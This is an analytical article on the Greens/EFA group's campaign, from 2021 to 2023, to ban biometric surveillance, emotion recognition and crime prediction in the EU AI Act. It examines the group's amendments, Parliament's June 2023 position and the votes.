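# The Greens/EFA campaign for biometric surveillance bans in the EU AI Act

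## What the Commission proposed in 2021 and what Greens/EFA wanted instead

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on the sale and use of AI systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. From then until negotiators settled the text in December 2023, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament (Green parties, regionalist parties and, in those years, the Pirates) tried to get three practices banned outright: identifying people at a distance by their faces or bodies, using machines to infer emotions, and predicting crime from data. The Commission had proposed banning live identification by police, with exceptions that Greens/EFA wanted removed. The Commission had proposed no ban on emotion recognition or crime prediction.

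### The practices in dispute

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, without their active participation, by comparing their faces or other bodily data with a database. *AI Act proposal* (Gross, 2021), a set of slides that the Commission showed to national governments, gives the example of cameras filming a town square while software checks every face against a police database. Unlocking a phone with one's face is different because the software only confirms that the user is the owner, and the Commission did not restrict that use.

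Emotion recognition means inferring a person's feelings or intentions from bodily data, for example when call centre software flags irritation in an employee's voice. Predictive policing means using data to forecast crime. The forecast can be about people, such as a score for how likely a released prisoner is to reoffend, or about places, such as a map of the streets where burglaries are likely that night.

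Biometric categorisation means sorting people into groups, such as by sex or ethnicity, using bodily data. "Biometric mass surveillance" is the campaign's name for untargeted biometric monitoring of public spaces, and the Act has no such category. Greens/EFA's *Protecting Privacy* uses the related term "biometric surveillance" for identification, emotion recognition and categorisation together, so any claim that someone has "banned" it needs checking against the Act's articles.

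Much of the dispute was about timing. Under the Commission's definitions, reprinted in the AI-Regulation Chair's *Facial Recognition-Related Provisions in the Draft AI Regulation* (2021), identification is "real-time" when the capture of the image, the comparison and the match happen without significant delay. Identification after a short delay still counts as real-time, so that police cannot avoid the rules by waiting. Everything else is "post" identification, in which software searches existing footage. Gross gave the example of a search for offenders in video from the G20 summit in Hamburg.

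The Commission gave two reasons for being stricter about live use. Live use can make a large part of the population feel constantly watched, and its immediacy leaves little chance to check or correct a result. The second reason distinguishes live from recorded images, but the first does so less well, since police who search footage of a demonstration a month later learn who was there as surely as police who watched it live.

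### Who decides, and who negotiated

The Commission proposes an EU law of this kind. Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member state governments, then decide on it as equals, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the file. Inside Parliament, committees amend the text first. A rapporteur leads the work for Parliament as a whole, and the other political groups name shadow rapporteurs to negotiate on their behalf. All members then vote on the result in plenary, and it becomes Parliament's position. Finally, Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate the final wording in closed meetings called trilogues.

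The committees on internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE) jointly led Parliament's work on the AI Act. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) names their co-rapporteurs as Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. A dispute over which committee was competent had delayed the work for months, according to Table.Media's *European Parliament starts negotiations on AI regulation* (2022), and joint work began only on 25 January 2022. By that June the committees had some 3,000 amendments to debate, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. The plenary voted on 14 June 2023, and the trilogues ran from then until December. A group could therefore win in Parliament and still lose in the trilogues, where Parliament had to negotiate with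 the governments that run the police.

Kim van Sparrentak was the group's shadow rapporteur in IMCO and Sergey Lagodinsky in LIBE (Greens/EFA, *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies*, 2023). Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member of the group who sat in LIBE, led its public campaign. He was shadow rapporteur for a separate report on AI in criminal law, which Parliament adopted in October 2021. Anna Cavazzini, a German Green, chaired IMCO.

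### The Commission's text

The proposal sorted AI systems by risk. Article 5 prohibited a short list of practices. The next category was high-risk systems, which companies could sell and authorities could use if the systems met requirements on testing, records and human oversight. Some other systems were subject only to a duty to inform people, and the great majority were subject to no new duties.

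Live identification by police was on the prohibited list, the only item there with exceptions. Article 5(1)(d) forbade police to use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless they strictly needed it for one of these purposes:

1. searching for particular victims of crime, missing children among them;
2. preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
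3. finding, identifying or prosecuting someone suspected of an offence on the European Arrest Warrant list, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least three years for it.

A member state first had to pass a law permitting such use, which could cover all three purposes or only some. Police then had to ask a judge or an independent administrative authority to approve each use, giving reasons. The judge or authority had to find the use necessary and proportionate, weighing the harm likely without it against the effects on everybody's rights, and police had to keep within limits on time, place and persons. In an urgent case, they could start using the system first and ask for approval during or afterwards. Gross gave an example of what the Commission had in mind, in which police have credible information that a wanted murderer is on the train from Madrid to Barcelona and run the system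 at the station for a limited time.

The exception for suspects is by far the widest. The arrest-warrant list has 32 kinds of offence, including murder and terrorism but also fraud, product piracy and helping people to enter a country without authorisation. The three-year threshold refers to the maximum sentence set by law, which may be far longer than a given suspect would get. In a recital (an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles), the Commission conceded that live identification would be much more necessary for some of these offences than for others. It left national law and the judge to determine which offences those were.

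The ban applied only to using the systems, so companies could still make and sell them. It also applied only to law enforcement. Gross listed the Danish football club Brøndby IF, which scans faces outside its stadium to spot excluded fans, among the cases it did not cover. It did not cover national security either. Companies that broke the Article 5 prohibitions risked fines of up to €30 million or 6% of annual turnover, but a police force could be fined only if its member state let regulators fine public authorities. People whom police scanned unlawfully had no explicit right to complain under the Act. On the day the proposal came out, Van Sparrentak had asked for a way for people to complain.

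Post identification counted as high-risk, as did live identification by private users such as Brøndby. At least two people had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it, and the system had to log when it ran, which database it searched and which images led to a match. The Commission also spoke of an independent check before such a system went into use, but Article 43 let a supplier assess itself if it had fully applied the EU's harmonised technical standards.

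The proposal treated emotion recognition more lightly, requiring users of such systems to tell the people exposed to them. Police and migration authorities also had to meet the high-risk requirements if they used AI as a lie detector or to read someone's emotional state. Predictive policing was classed as high-risk, so police could use it subject to those requirements. The 2021 annex of high-risk systems, reprinted beside the later amendments in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), listed software that scores a person's risk of offending or reoffending and software that predicts offences from profiles of people or from the past crimes of individuals and groups. Software that forecasts where crime will happen without profiling anyone seems to fit neither entry, in which case it would have faced no requirements as a policing tool.

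### The group's case for a ban

In Greens/EFA's press release *Commission proposal on AI good first step* (2021), Van Sparrentak called the proposal "an essential first step", while Breyer called its procedural requirements "a mere smokescreen".

Breyer's main objection, made in *Majority of Respondents to European Poll and Greens/EFA Call on Commission*, was that people who feel constantly watched "cannot freely and courageously stand up for their rights". Someone who expects software to identify everyone at a demonstration may stay at home, or go and keep quiet. The group also argued that the systems make mistakes that bring innocent people under suspicion, and Breyer cited error rates to support this. In Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021), Breyer added that the technology "systematically discriminates against under-represented groups".

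The Commission had accepted most of this in its own recitals, writing that live identification by police could "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and deter people from assembling, and that technical inaccuracies could produce biased results by age, ethnicity, sex or disability. The two sides disagreed on the remedy. The Commission proposed to address error and bias through testing, better data and review by a second person. If those measures work, the accuracy argument for a ban weakens as the technology improves.

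The chilling effect is harder to address by improving accuracy, because a system that never errs is better at watching people. Narrow exceptions do not fully address it either, because the software has to compare every face that passes through a station to find one kidnapped child. Limits of time and place reduce the number of people scanned, but everyone within those limits is still scanned. It is unclear how strongly people would react to a two-hour scan of one station, and neither Breyer's press releases nor the Commission's recitals contain a measurement.

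The group overstated some of its claims. Breyer said that the proposal would bring high-risk facial recognition in public spaces "to the entire European Union", although each member state could choose not to allow live use by police. Lagodinsky said in June 2023 that the bans in Parliament's position "were not part of the Commission proposal". This is true of the bans on emotion recognition and predictive policing, but Article 5(1)(d) of the proposal already banned live biometric identification by police in public spaces, with exceptions.

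The EU's privacy regulators agreed with the group on the main point, though. In June 2021 they called for a ban on facial recognition in all publicly accessible spaces. Fortune (2021) quoted Cavazzini as saying that the proposal "unfortunately does not include" such a ban.

### The letter of 40 members and von der Leyen's answer

The argument began before the Commission published its proposal. A draft leaked to the news site Politico in mid-April 2021, and 40 members of Parliament from several parties wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and five other commissioners on 15 April. Breyer was listed first, and van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky also signed. Rasmus Andresen, another signatory, put the full text online as *MEP Letter to the Commission on Artificial Intelligence and Biometric Surveillance* (2021).

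The draft they had read differed from the proposal the Commission published six days later. The draft contained a general ban on AI for indiscriminate surveillance, which the signatories wanted to fix. The ban seemed to apply only to systems that affect "all natural persons", and no system does. A second paragraph exempted public authorities, and private firms acting for them, when their aim was "to safeguard public security". The signatories objected that governments use that aim to justify mass surveillance, and that courts had consistently annulled laws on the bulk processing of personal data. They asked for a clear ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces, and for another on software that infers characteristics such as gender, sexuality, ethnicity or disability. They also feared that the draft's rules on remote identification could become a new legal basis for practices that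 data protection law prohibited at the time.

The published Article 5 dropped the public-security exemption, but it also dropped the general ban on indiscriminate surveillance. The ban on live identification by police, with its three exceptions, replaced that general ban.

Commission President von der Leyen (2021) answered Breyer on 10 May. She agreed that mass surveillance technologies risk "having a chilling effect on our democratic principles", and that the unconditional use of remote identification could deter people from assembling. She then defended narrow exceptions, citing missing children and a specific, imminent terrorist threat as examples. She also mentioned help for visually impaired people, which a ban on police use would not have affected.

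The concession was limited, because von der Leyen objected to "unconditional use" and the Commission's proposal attached conditions, whereas the signatories objected to untargeted monitoring under any conditions. The examples also fit the exceptions for victims and threats far better than the exception for suspects, which the letter described as covering "serious crimes" but gave no example of.

Von der Leyen's reply was firmer on the legal basis. She wrote that the Act would complement data protection law and was not meant to weaken it. In a recital, the Commission said the Act was not meant to provide the legal basis for police to process personal data, so a government that wanted live identification would still have to legislate for it. Instead of the requested ban on inferring gender, sexuality or ethnicity, she offered a duty to inform the people concerned and, in fields such as employment,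 policing and border control, the requirements for high-risk systems.

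## How the group's amendments would have worked, and what Parliament adopted

Parliament's two rapporteurs produced the first draft of its changes in April 2022. Benifei and Tudorache (2022), in *Draft Report*, added only one ban to the Commission's list of prohibited practices. It covered software that scores a person's risk of offending or reoffending, or that predicts offences from people's profiles, personality traits or past crimes. They wrote that predictive policing "violates human dignity and the presumption of innocence" and carries a particular risk of discrimination. They built the clause from two entries in the Commission's list of high-risk systems, so, like those entries, it did not clearly cover crime maps made without profiling anyone.

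The rapporteurs' draft left the Commission's clause on live identification unchanged. They said the draft covered the points on which they "could easily agree", so they presumably could not easily agree on facial recognition.

Lagodinsky's amendments followed on 13 June 2022. Parltrack, a website that republishes parliamentary records, lists well over a dozen that would add bans to Article 5 or widen existing ones.

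### Identification without exceptions

Amendment 1242 removed the words that limited the Commission's ban on live identification by police. Deleting "real-time" made the ban apply regardless of when the software matched a face, and deleting "for the purpose of law enforcement" extended it to others, such as football clubs and supermarkets. Lagodinsky added development and sale to the ban on use. The ban also extended to online spaces, so matching a stranger's photograph against public profile pictures would presumably have been banned.

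Three further amendments (1248, 1259 and 1279) deleted the exceptions for victims, imminent threats and suspects. Four more (1349, 1366, 1377 and 1388) deleted the authorisation procedure for those exceptions. Police could not have used biometric scanning in a station, even to look for a kidnapped child.

Campaigners had asked for much the same. Statewatch's *EU* reports that in May 2022 they demanded a ban on all remote identification in public spaces that would leave phone unlocking and electronic passport gates legal. According to Biometric Update's *Defining remote biometric identification technically and legally*, the digital rights network EDRi wanted the ban to apply to all users, to both live and recorded images, and to the internet.

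The group also changed what counted as a remote identification system. The Commission's definition covered systems "for the purpose of" identifying people at a distance, and amendment 1055 covered systems "capable of" it. The change would stop a supplier from escaping the ban by selling a face-matching camera as a visitor counter. But the *Position paper on proposed amendments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) from Eurosmart, an industry association, urged members to reject this amendment and five others to the same definition, arguing that they would cover systems nobody used for identification and uses people had consented to. This objection is stronger when the definition is read together with the ban on development. The maker of general face-matching software cannot control whether a customer points it at a street, and under the group's text the maker might have broken the law before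 any customer did.

### Searches of recorded footage

Amendment 1242 did not distinguish between live and recorded images and contained no exceptions. As worded, it would have made it illegal for police investigating a stabbing on a railway platform to run that evening's footage through face-matching software.

Amendment 1064, however, rewrote the Commission's definition of "real-time" identification, replacing speed with a test of whether the matching happened "on a continuous or large-scale basis over a period of time" and without being limited to a particular past incident. A search of one evening's footage for one attacker is limited to a past incident, so it would fail this test. Amendment 1065 deleted the definition of "post" identification.

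This would have made the search lawful only if Lagodinsky also struck the word "real-time" from the term that 1064 defined, which is uncertain. If he did, the narrower definition would have applied to remote identification in general, and therefore to the ban, so Article 5 would not have prohibited the search. If he did not, the definition would have applied to a term that the ban no longer used, and the search would have remained illegal.

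Both versions are awkward. The first gives one term two definitions, since amendment 1055 also defined it. The second defines a term that the group had removed from the rest of Article 5. The drafters probably meant to exempt searches tied to an incident, because the words about a past incident are hard to explain otherwise. If so, their "total" ban was narrower and less tidy than EDRi's. A government could even have argued that a live search for a known murderer was limited to a past incident.

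Another weakness was that the wording did not settle whether the ban applied to searches of recorded footage. It covered identification systems "in publicly accessible spaces", but officers search recordings in a police station. A court would probably have looked at where the camera stood.

### Emotions, categories and behaviour

The group's Amendment 1295 would have banned the sale and use of emotion recognition everywhere, except for individuals using it as an assistive technology. It would have prohibited software that detects irritation in call centre staff's voices, for example, but allowed an app that tells a blind user whether the person opposite is smiling.

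The group's definition of emotion recognition may have weakened the ban, however. Amendment 1038 extended it to "thoughts" and "states of mind" but still required the system to work from biometric data, which in EU data protection law means data that allow or confirm a person's identification. The ban might therefore not have covered software that detects irritation in a voice but cannot tell whose voice it is. Benifei and Tudorache had avoided this problem in April by adding "biometrics-based data", such as facial expressions, pulse, gait and keystrokes, whether or not they identify anyone. The group used that broader term in its definition of categorisation but apparently not in its definition of emotion recognition.

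Amendment 1289, the least carefully limited of the group's main clauses, would have banned biometric categorisation without exception. The group's definition covered traits including ethnic origin, sexual orientation, age, hair colour, health and personality. A ban this broad would have spared courts from deciding which traits are sensitive and stopped police from using hair colour as a proxy for ethnicity. It would also have banned software that estimates visitors' ages to keep children off gambling sites and, read literally, medical devices that sort patients by the rhythm of their pulse.

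Amendment 1304 would have banned developing, selling and using automated analysis of how people behave in public, which none of the group's other amendments clearly covered. Such software can alert a guard when someone loiters, runs or lies down, without identifying the person or inferring their emotions. The ban's wording, "including online", could have covered much of online advertising. Amendment 1306 covered systems that could be used to constantly monitor workers or students to catch rule-breaking.

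### Crime prediction, borders and databases

The group's ban on prediction, amendment 1318, closed the gap in the rapporteurs' draft by naming "locations" alongside persons and groups. Police could not have used maps that predict burglaries or scores that predict reoffending. The ban applied to all public authorities and to "rule-breaking" as well as crime, so it seems to reach well beyond policing, for example to a tax office that ranks returns by the likelihood of a false declaration. The rapporteurs' draft was stricter in another respect, because it would have banned both selling and using the software, including for private users, whereas the group's amendment would have banned only use by public authorities.

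Three amendments concerned migration. The group wanted to stop authorities from:

- profiling individual migrants or scoring them as security, health or irregular-migration risks, except to identify care needs (1323);
- using AI lie detectors, a ban that also covered police (1329);
- using remote identification in migration management, border surveillance or humanitarian aid (1340).

Two more amendments concerned the databases that software compares faces against. Amendment 1334 banned the development of private biometric databases and their use by police. Amendment 1336 banned building such databases by indiscriminately scraping social media profiles or CCTV footage.

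The group also proposed a catch-all ban. Amendment 1155 would have prohibited any AI practice likely to harm "the essence of any fundamental right", and 1346 would have let the Commission add further systems to the list on that ground. This would have helped with technologies that nobody had foreseen in 2022, but it would also have left suppliers and police unsure what was illegal, because lawyers can dispute what counts as the essence of a right.

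### Parliament's position of June 2023

The official version of Parliament's position, published seven months after the vote, contains six of the group's bans in some form (European Parliament, 2024).

| Practice | Group's amendments, June 2022 | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | No development, sale or use, online included | No use by anyone, no exceptions; physical spaces only | Whole as to use; sale and online spaces dropped |
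| Identification on recordings | No development, sale or use, possibly sparing searches tied to one incident | No use, except a court-approved search for a specific serious crime | Adopted with an exception |
| Biometric categorisation | All of it | Sensitive or protected traits; some therapeutic uses exempt | Narrowed |
| Emotion recognition | Everywhere, except as a personal assistive tool | Policing, border management, workplaces and education | Narrowed |
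| Crime prediction about people | No use by public authorities | No sale or use by anyone | Adopted, with a different scope |
| Crime prediction about places | No use by public authorities | No separate ban | Failed, on the likelier reading |
| Scraped databases | Faces and other biometric data | Faces only | Narrowed |
| Private databases used by police | Ban | No separate ban | Failed |
| Behaviour analysis in public | Ban, online included | No ban | Failed |
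| Migration profiling, lie detectors, identification at borders | Three bans | No separate bans | Failed, with some overlap |

The group got nearly everything it wanted on live identification. Parliament deleted all three exceptions and the authorisation procedure, and it extended the ban from police to everyone. The one substantial loss was that Parliament did not ban development and sale. This mattered outside the EU because Parliament also applied the Act to European companies that supply prohibited systems abroad. A company could not have exported software that sorts people by ethnicity, but it could apparently still have sold live facial recognition to a foreign police force, since the ban covered only the use of that technology.

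For recordings, Parliament required prior court approval and a "targeted search" connected to a specific serious offence that had already happened. Agence Europe reported that the centre-right European People's Party had obtained this exception as a compromise. The exception was narrow because the offence had to be of a kind listed in Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which includes terrorism, human trafficking, corruption and organised crime but not murder as such. Police investigating the stabbing on the platform might have had no right to search the footage unless they could link the attack to terrorism or a gang. If amendment 1064 did exempt searches tied to an incident, Parliament's text was stricter than the group's own, because the group's exemption required neither court approval nor an offence from a set list.

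Parliament also avoided the group's problem with the desk in the police station by referring to "recorded footage of publicly accessible spaces".

The narrower emotion recognition ban left shops, advertisers and carmakers free to use the technology, subject to other rules. Within the four settings, though, Parliament's wording was broader than the group's. It prohibited AI systems that "infer emotions", whether or not they used biometric data, so software that infers an employee's mood from emails would seem to count. An AI lie detector at the border would be illegal if it worked by inferring fear or stress. If its makers claimed that it detected deception directly, its legality would be less clear, whereas the group's separate ban on lie detectors would have prohibited it.

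Article 5 itself did not list the "sensitive or protected" traits covered by the categorisation ban. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) gives gender, race, ethnicity, citizenship status, religion and political orientation as examples. Parliament exempted systems for approved therapeutic purposes if the people concerned gave specific informed consent, which solved part of the medical problem in the group's version. Unlike that version, Parliament's ban covered hair colour only if someone used it to infer a protected trait.

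### Whether Parliament banned crime maps

Accounts of the prediction clause differ. Computer Weekly reported that the committees had banned both individual and place-based systems. The adopted clause mentions "the person's location", which the rapporteurs' April draft had not, but it lists location among the characteristics of the person being assessed. The clause plainly bans a system that marks a released prisoner as likely to reoffend because of the district they live in.

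Crime maps made only from the dates and addresses of past burglaries probably stayed legal. Parliament did not adopt the Greens/EFA wording that would have barred authorities from making predictions about "locations" as well as persons and groups. One could argue that the clause still covers these maps because it also names "past criminal behaviour of natural persons", and burglary records are records of such behaviour even if nobody knows who the burglars were. That stretches the words, since the software assesses no person or group.

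### The late attempt on behaviour analysis, and who proposed what

A week before the plenary vote, Breyer, Daly and colleagues (2023) tried to restore the missing ban on behaviour analysis. *Amendment 1* would have prohibited AI systems that detect, monitor or analyse people's behaviour at a distance in publicly accessible spaces. They had dropped the group's references to development and to online spaces, which made the clause easier to defend. They argued that such "suspicion machines" teach people to conform, report countless innocent people and do little for policing. About 60 members signed, but Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak did not, possibly because they had negotiated the committees' text. Parliament did not include the ban in the position it adopted.

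Greens/EFA announced that members had voted to "fully ban biometric mass surveillance" in public spaces. That was accurate for live identification, but under Article 5 a city could still have run software on its cameras to flag unusual behaviour, and police could have searched recordings with a court's approval.

Only one of the six bans, the one on live identification, built on a ban in the Commission's proposal, but the group did not originate all of the other five. The rapporteurs' draft had included the ban on person-based prediction two months before the group's amendments. In October 2021, Parliament had called for a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public, and Article 19's *Open letter to MEPs* (2022) quoted that passage. Lagodinsky was also not alone in the 2022 round of amendments. EDRi's *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a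 ban* (2022) counted 24 members, representing 158, who demanded a complete ban on biometric mass surveillance in that round.

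## How the group and its allies won a majority in Parliament

Greens/EFA held about a tenth of Parliament's 705 seats, so it needed votes from larger groups to pass its amendments. The Social Democrats (S&D) and The Left largely agreed with it on facial recognition, but the three groups together had only around 250 seats. The liberal Renew group had about 100 more, enough for a majority. The largest group, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), wanted to keep the Commission's exceptions for police.

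### Campaigners and lawmakers

The group's main ally outside Parliament was Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of campaign organisations led by EDRi. The coalition ran a European citizens' initiative, a formal petition that the Commission must answer if a million people sign it. EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) put the campaign's support at eighty organisations and 250,000 people, and Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023) mentioned a petition by 250,000 citizens. Those figures seem to cover the whole campaign, so the official initiative probably gathered less than a quarter of the million signatures required.

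The campaigners had more success with members of Parliament. In March 2021, 116 members wrote to the Commission asking for limits on AI that endangers fundamental rights. A month later, 40 members sent a narrower letter on biometric surveillance.

While Parliament was still working out its position, ten members from several groups hosted a joint hearing with twenty NGOs, and Patrick Breyer moderated it. According to Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*, the NGOs described what authorities in their own countries were already using. Few members could have collected that information themselves. The speakers included Germany's Chaos Computer Club, France's La Quadrature du Net and Bits of Freedom from the Netherlands.

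The lawmakers contributed votes, drafting and knowledge of the negotiations. Svenja Hahn, Renew's shadow rapporteur in IMCO, told the NGOs that member states wanted these tools and that only Germany opposed them in the Council, because of its government's coalition agreement. She asked the campaigners to raise public awareness in their home countries, where members of the European Parliament had less influence. Benifei promised to try for "a complete ban" that would also cover private spaces and recorded images.

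Lagodinsky told the hearing that Renew agreed on banning mass surveillance but not yet on a list of banned practices. This was a large gap, because a law has to name the practices it prohibits.

### The study of surveillance in member states

The group also commissioned a study, *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states* (Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues, 2021), which surveys the technology, its use in Europe and the law, then examines five cases (Brussels airport, Rotterdam, Nice, three German cities and Hungary). For each case, it describes the system's legal basis, who opposed it and what effects it had. Five case studies can show how such systems came into use, but not how common they are.

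In 2017 Brussels airport acquired four cameras connected to facial recognition software for the airport police, without the knowledge of the body that supervises police data in Belgium. That body later ruled that their use did not meet the legal conditions. The head of the federal police had defended the cameras by comparing them to number-plate readers, which were legal.

The Rotterdam project used street lamps with cameras and microphones to look for burglars by their behaviour, without recording anything specific to an individual. When the trial ended in March 2021, it had not gathered enough data for a computer to pick out suspicious movements. The equipment was switched off but stayed in place, and the local police had already shown interest in getting access to the cameras.

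Nice and Marseille tried facial recognition at a high school in each city. A court ruled the project unlawful because pupils could not freely consent to a request from their school.

These cases support the group's claim that authorities were trying out such systems with little public scrutiny. They are weaker evidence that Europe needed a new ban, since existing law had blocked the Brussels and Nice projects. Ragazzi and colleagues doubted that such legal obstacles would last, at least in Belgium, where police were pressing for facial recognition and the interior minister seemed open to it. A national parliament can change its own law but cannot repeal an EU ban. The Rotterdam case supports banning behaviour analysis, because a ban on identification would not have affected it.

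Ragazzi and colleagues also described the use of remote identification in Europe as mainly experimental and local, so a ban would have done more to prevent future systems than to shut down existing ones.

They sorted the political debate into four positions:

1. active promotion of the technology;
2. support with safeguards;
3. a moratorium;
4. an outright ban.

The Commission's proposal fits the second position. In January 2020, Parliament had only asked the Commission to assess what a moratorium would mean, while several NGOs already wanted a ban.

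### Two polls with different answers

The day before the Commission published its proposal, Breyer cited a YouGov survey from March 2021 as proof that most Europeans opposed biometric mass surveillance. In ten EU countries, 55% of respondents who took a position were against facial recognition in public spaces, as were 61% of those aged 18 to 34. Breyer did not say how many people had taken no position. If more than about 9% of the sample had taken none, fewer than half of everyone asked were opposed.

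Three years later, a survey by IE University in Madrid seemed to find the reverse. Biometric Update's *75% of Europeans support police and military use of AI* reported that nearly three-quarters of the more than 3,000 people surveyed in ten European countries supported such use, including facial recognition and biometric data for surveillance. Support was highest in Romania (84.7%), and opposition was highest in France (32.1%).

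The wording probably explains much of the difference. People asked about cameras in public spaces are likely to think of being watched, while people asked about the police and the army are likely to think of crime and war. Russia also invaded Ukraine between the two surveys. Younger people were more opposed in both. Ikhlaq Sidhu, a dean at IE University, doubted that the public had thought through the consequences.

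As reported, neither poll included a question about whether police should be allowed to scan a station for a missing child, which members of Parliament had to decide. The YouGov figure showed that many people were uneasy about facial recognition, but it was poor evidence that a majority supported a ban without exceptions.

### The claim that 99% of matches are false

Breyer said in 2021 that innocent people fall under suspicion "in up to 99% of cases". Even quite accurate software can produce such a figure.

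Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station and police are looking for 10 of them. Software that recognises 80% of wanted people finds 8. If it also wrongly matches 0.5% of the other 99,990, it produces about 500 false matches. About 98% of all matches are false, even though the software was right about 99.5% of the innocent passers-by. Because so few people in a crowd are wanted, even a small error rate among the rest produces far more false matches than true ones.

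The result therefore depends heavily on the error rate. If the software still finds 8 of the 10 wanted people, the figures change as follows:

| Innocent people wrongly matched | False matches per 100,000 passers-by | Share of all matches that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 93% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 56% |
| 0.0003% | 0.3 | 4% |

The last row is close to the ten false alerts from more than three million scanned faces that London's Metropolitan Police reported for the year to September 2025. It is probably too favourable, though, because the 80% may not hold. Police can reduce false alerts by having the software report only very close matches, but it then tends to miss more of the people they want.

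Breyer's figure was thus plausible for a system with the first row's error rate, but it is badly out of date for one like London's. In June 2023 he also changed the wording to "false alarm rates as high as 99%". A false alarm rate usually means the share of innocent people the software flags, which is 0.5% in the first row, so the new wording made the technology sound about 200 times worse than the example.

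Other supporters of a ban opposed biometric surveillance regardless of its accuracy. At the joint hearing, Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, said they could not accept such systems even if the systems made no mistakes.

### How the liberals changed sides

Parliament first backed a ban on 6 October 2021, in the resolution on AI in criminal law that Breyer had helped to negotiate. The resolution passed by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. It was not binding, so members could support it without settling what the AI Act would say.

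Early in 2022, Renew had not settled its position on a ban. Its co-rapporteur, Tudorache, opposed including one in the Act and saw a legitimate role for facial recognition in policing. By September, he was saying that "the mood has changed" and that most of Renew now supported a ban, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*. The reason given was that Renew had concluded, on closer study, that exceptions for police would be very hard to control.

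Tudorache's argument was close to the campaigners', although he did not credit them. Their influence is hard to separate from that of the EU's privacy regulators, who had called for a ban in June 2021, or from the liberal Renew group's own views on civil liberties. When Renew changed sides, it gave supporters of a ban about half the seats in Parliament.

On 11 May 2023 the two lead committees approved the ban in a separate vote by 57 to 36, with 10 abstentions, according to European Pirates' *AI Act* (2023). They then approved the whole text by 83 to 7, with 12 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists 26 of the 29 EPP members who took part in this final vote as supporting the text, although their group had just lost on facial recognition.

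None of the six members of The Left voted for it, and four voted against. Two of those four explained their objections in the plenary debate a month later. Kateřina Konečná said that the text let employers monitor workers with AI without their consent, and Cornelia Ernst wanted the ban on facial recognition to cover recordings too.

### The EPP's case for exceptions

The EPP tried again before the plenary vote to bring back live identification, proposing amendments to allow its use to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and catch suspects in serious crimes. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act', EPP lobbying* reported that this surprised other members, because the EPP had already obtained the clause allowing police to search recordings with a court's approval.

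MEPs disagreed over whether the EPP had broken its word. In the debate of 13 June, recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), Lagodinsky asked Andreas Schwab, a German EPP member, whether it was right for the EPP to stab its own negotiator in the back. Schwab replied that the EPP had also asked for separate votes on these questions in committee. According to The European Conservative, the EPP also said that the agreement left it free to table amendments, but other groups denied this.

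Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member, made the EPP's main argument: "When a child goes missing, every second counts." Lenaers said 76% of the abducted children who do not survive die within three hours, and that Parliament should discuss how to use AI to protect citizens as well as how to protect them from it. Schwab said the EPP also wanted to keep total surveillance illegal, and asked for respect for countries that had suffered from terrorism. Javier Zarzalejos, from Spain, complained that opponents brought up China whenever anyone raised a legitimate security concern, and said the EPP was talking about specific exceptions in European states under the rule of law.

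Lenaers's figure is a good reason to act quickly, but it does not show that facial recognition would find a child in time. Police would also need a usable photograph and a working camera on the right route. But Parliament's text did bar police from scanning live images for an abducted child. It let them search recordings only for offences on the EU treaty's list, which includes human trafficking and the sexual exploitation of children but not abduction as such.

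Among the ban's supporters, Breyer replied that courts always have thousands of people on wanted lists, so exceptions for wanted people would allow scanning all the time. This objection is strong against the exception for suspects but weaker against a search for one child over a few hours. Lagodinsky pointed to Russia, where police had used facial recognition to pull people out of the metro for political reasons, and noted that the Russian authorities had also acted under criminal law. Zarzalejos's point about the rule of law answers this only as long as a country upholds the rule of law. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate in Greens/EFA, asked members to imagine the worst politician in their own country in control of the cameras.

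Breyer also told the chamber that biometric mass surveillance had never found a terrorist or prevented an attack. Even if true, this proved little, because Ragazzi and colleagues had found that most European systems were local experiments. Benifei said, more carefully, that the cameras had no proven benefit for public safety.

Opposition to the exceptions came from the right as well as from the left and the liberals. Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the conservative ECR group, warned that exceptions for terrorists and missing children would gradually spread to other suspects. The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act* quoted Markus Buchheit of the far-right Alternative for Germany comparing the EPP's position to that of the Chinese Communist Party.

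### The votes of 14 June 2023

The plenary rejected the EPP's exceptions, but it also rejected the additional ban on behaviour analysis that Breyer and others had proposed. The counts come from The Irish Times' *Battle over facial recognition as EU makes groundbreaking AI law* (2023), Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso's *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, and Breyer.

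| Question | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification to find missing people (EPP) | 268 | 300 | not reported |
| Recital saying that benefits can outweigh the risks (EPP) | 233 | 327 | not reported |
| Ban on live identification, probably the committees' clause | 335 | 235 | not reported |
| Ban on behaviour analysis in public | 277 | 306 | 38 |
| Parliament's position as a whole | 499 | 28 | 93 |

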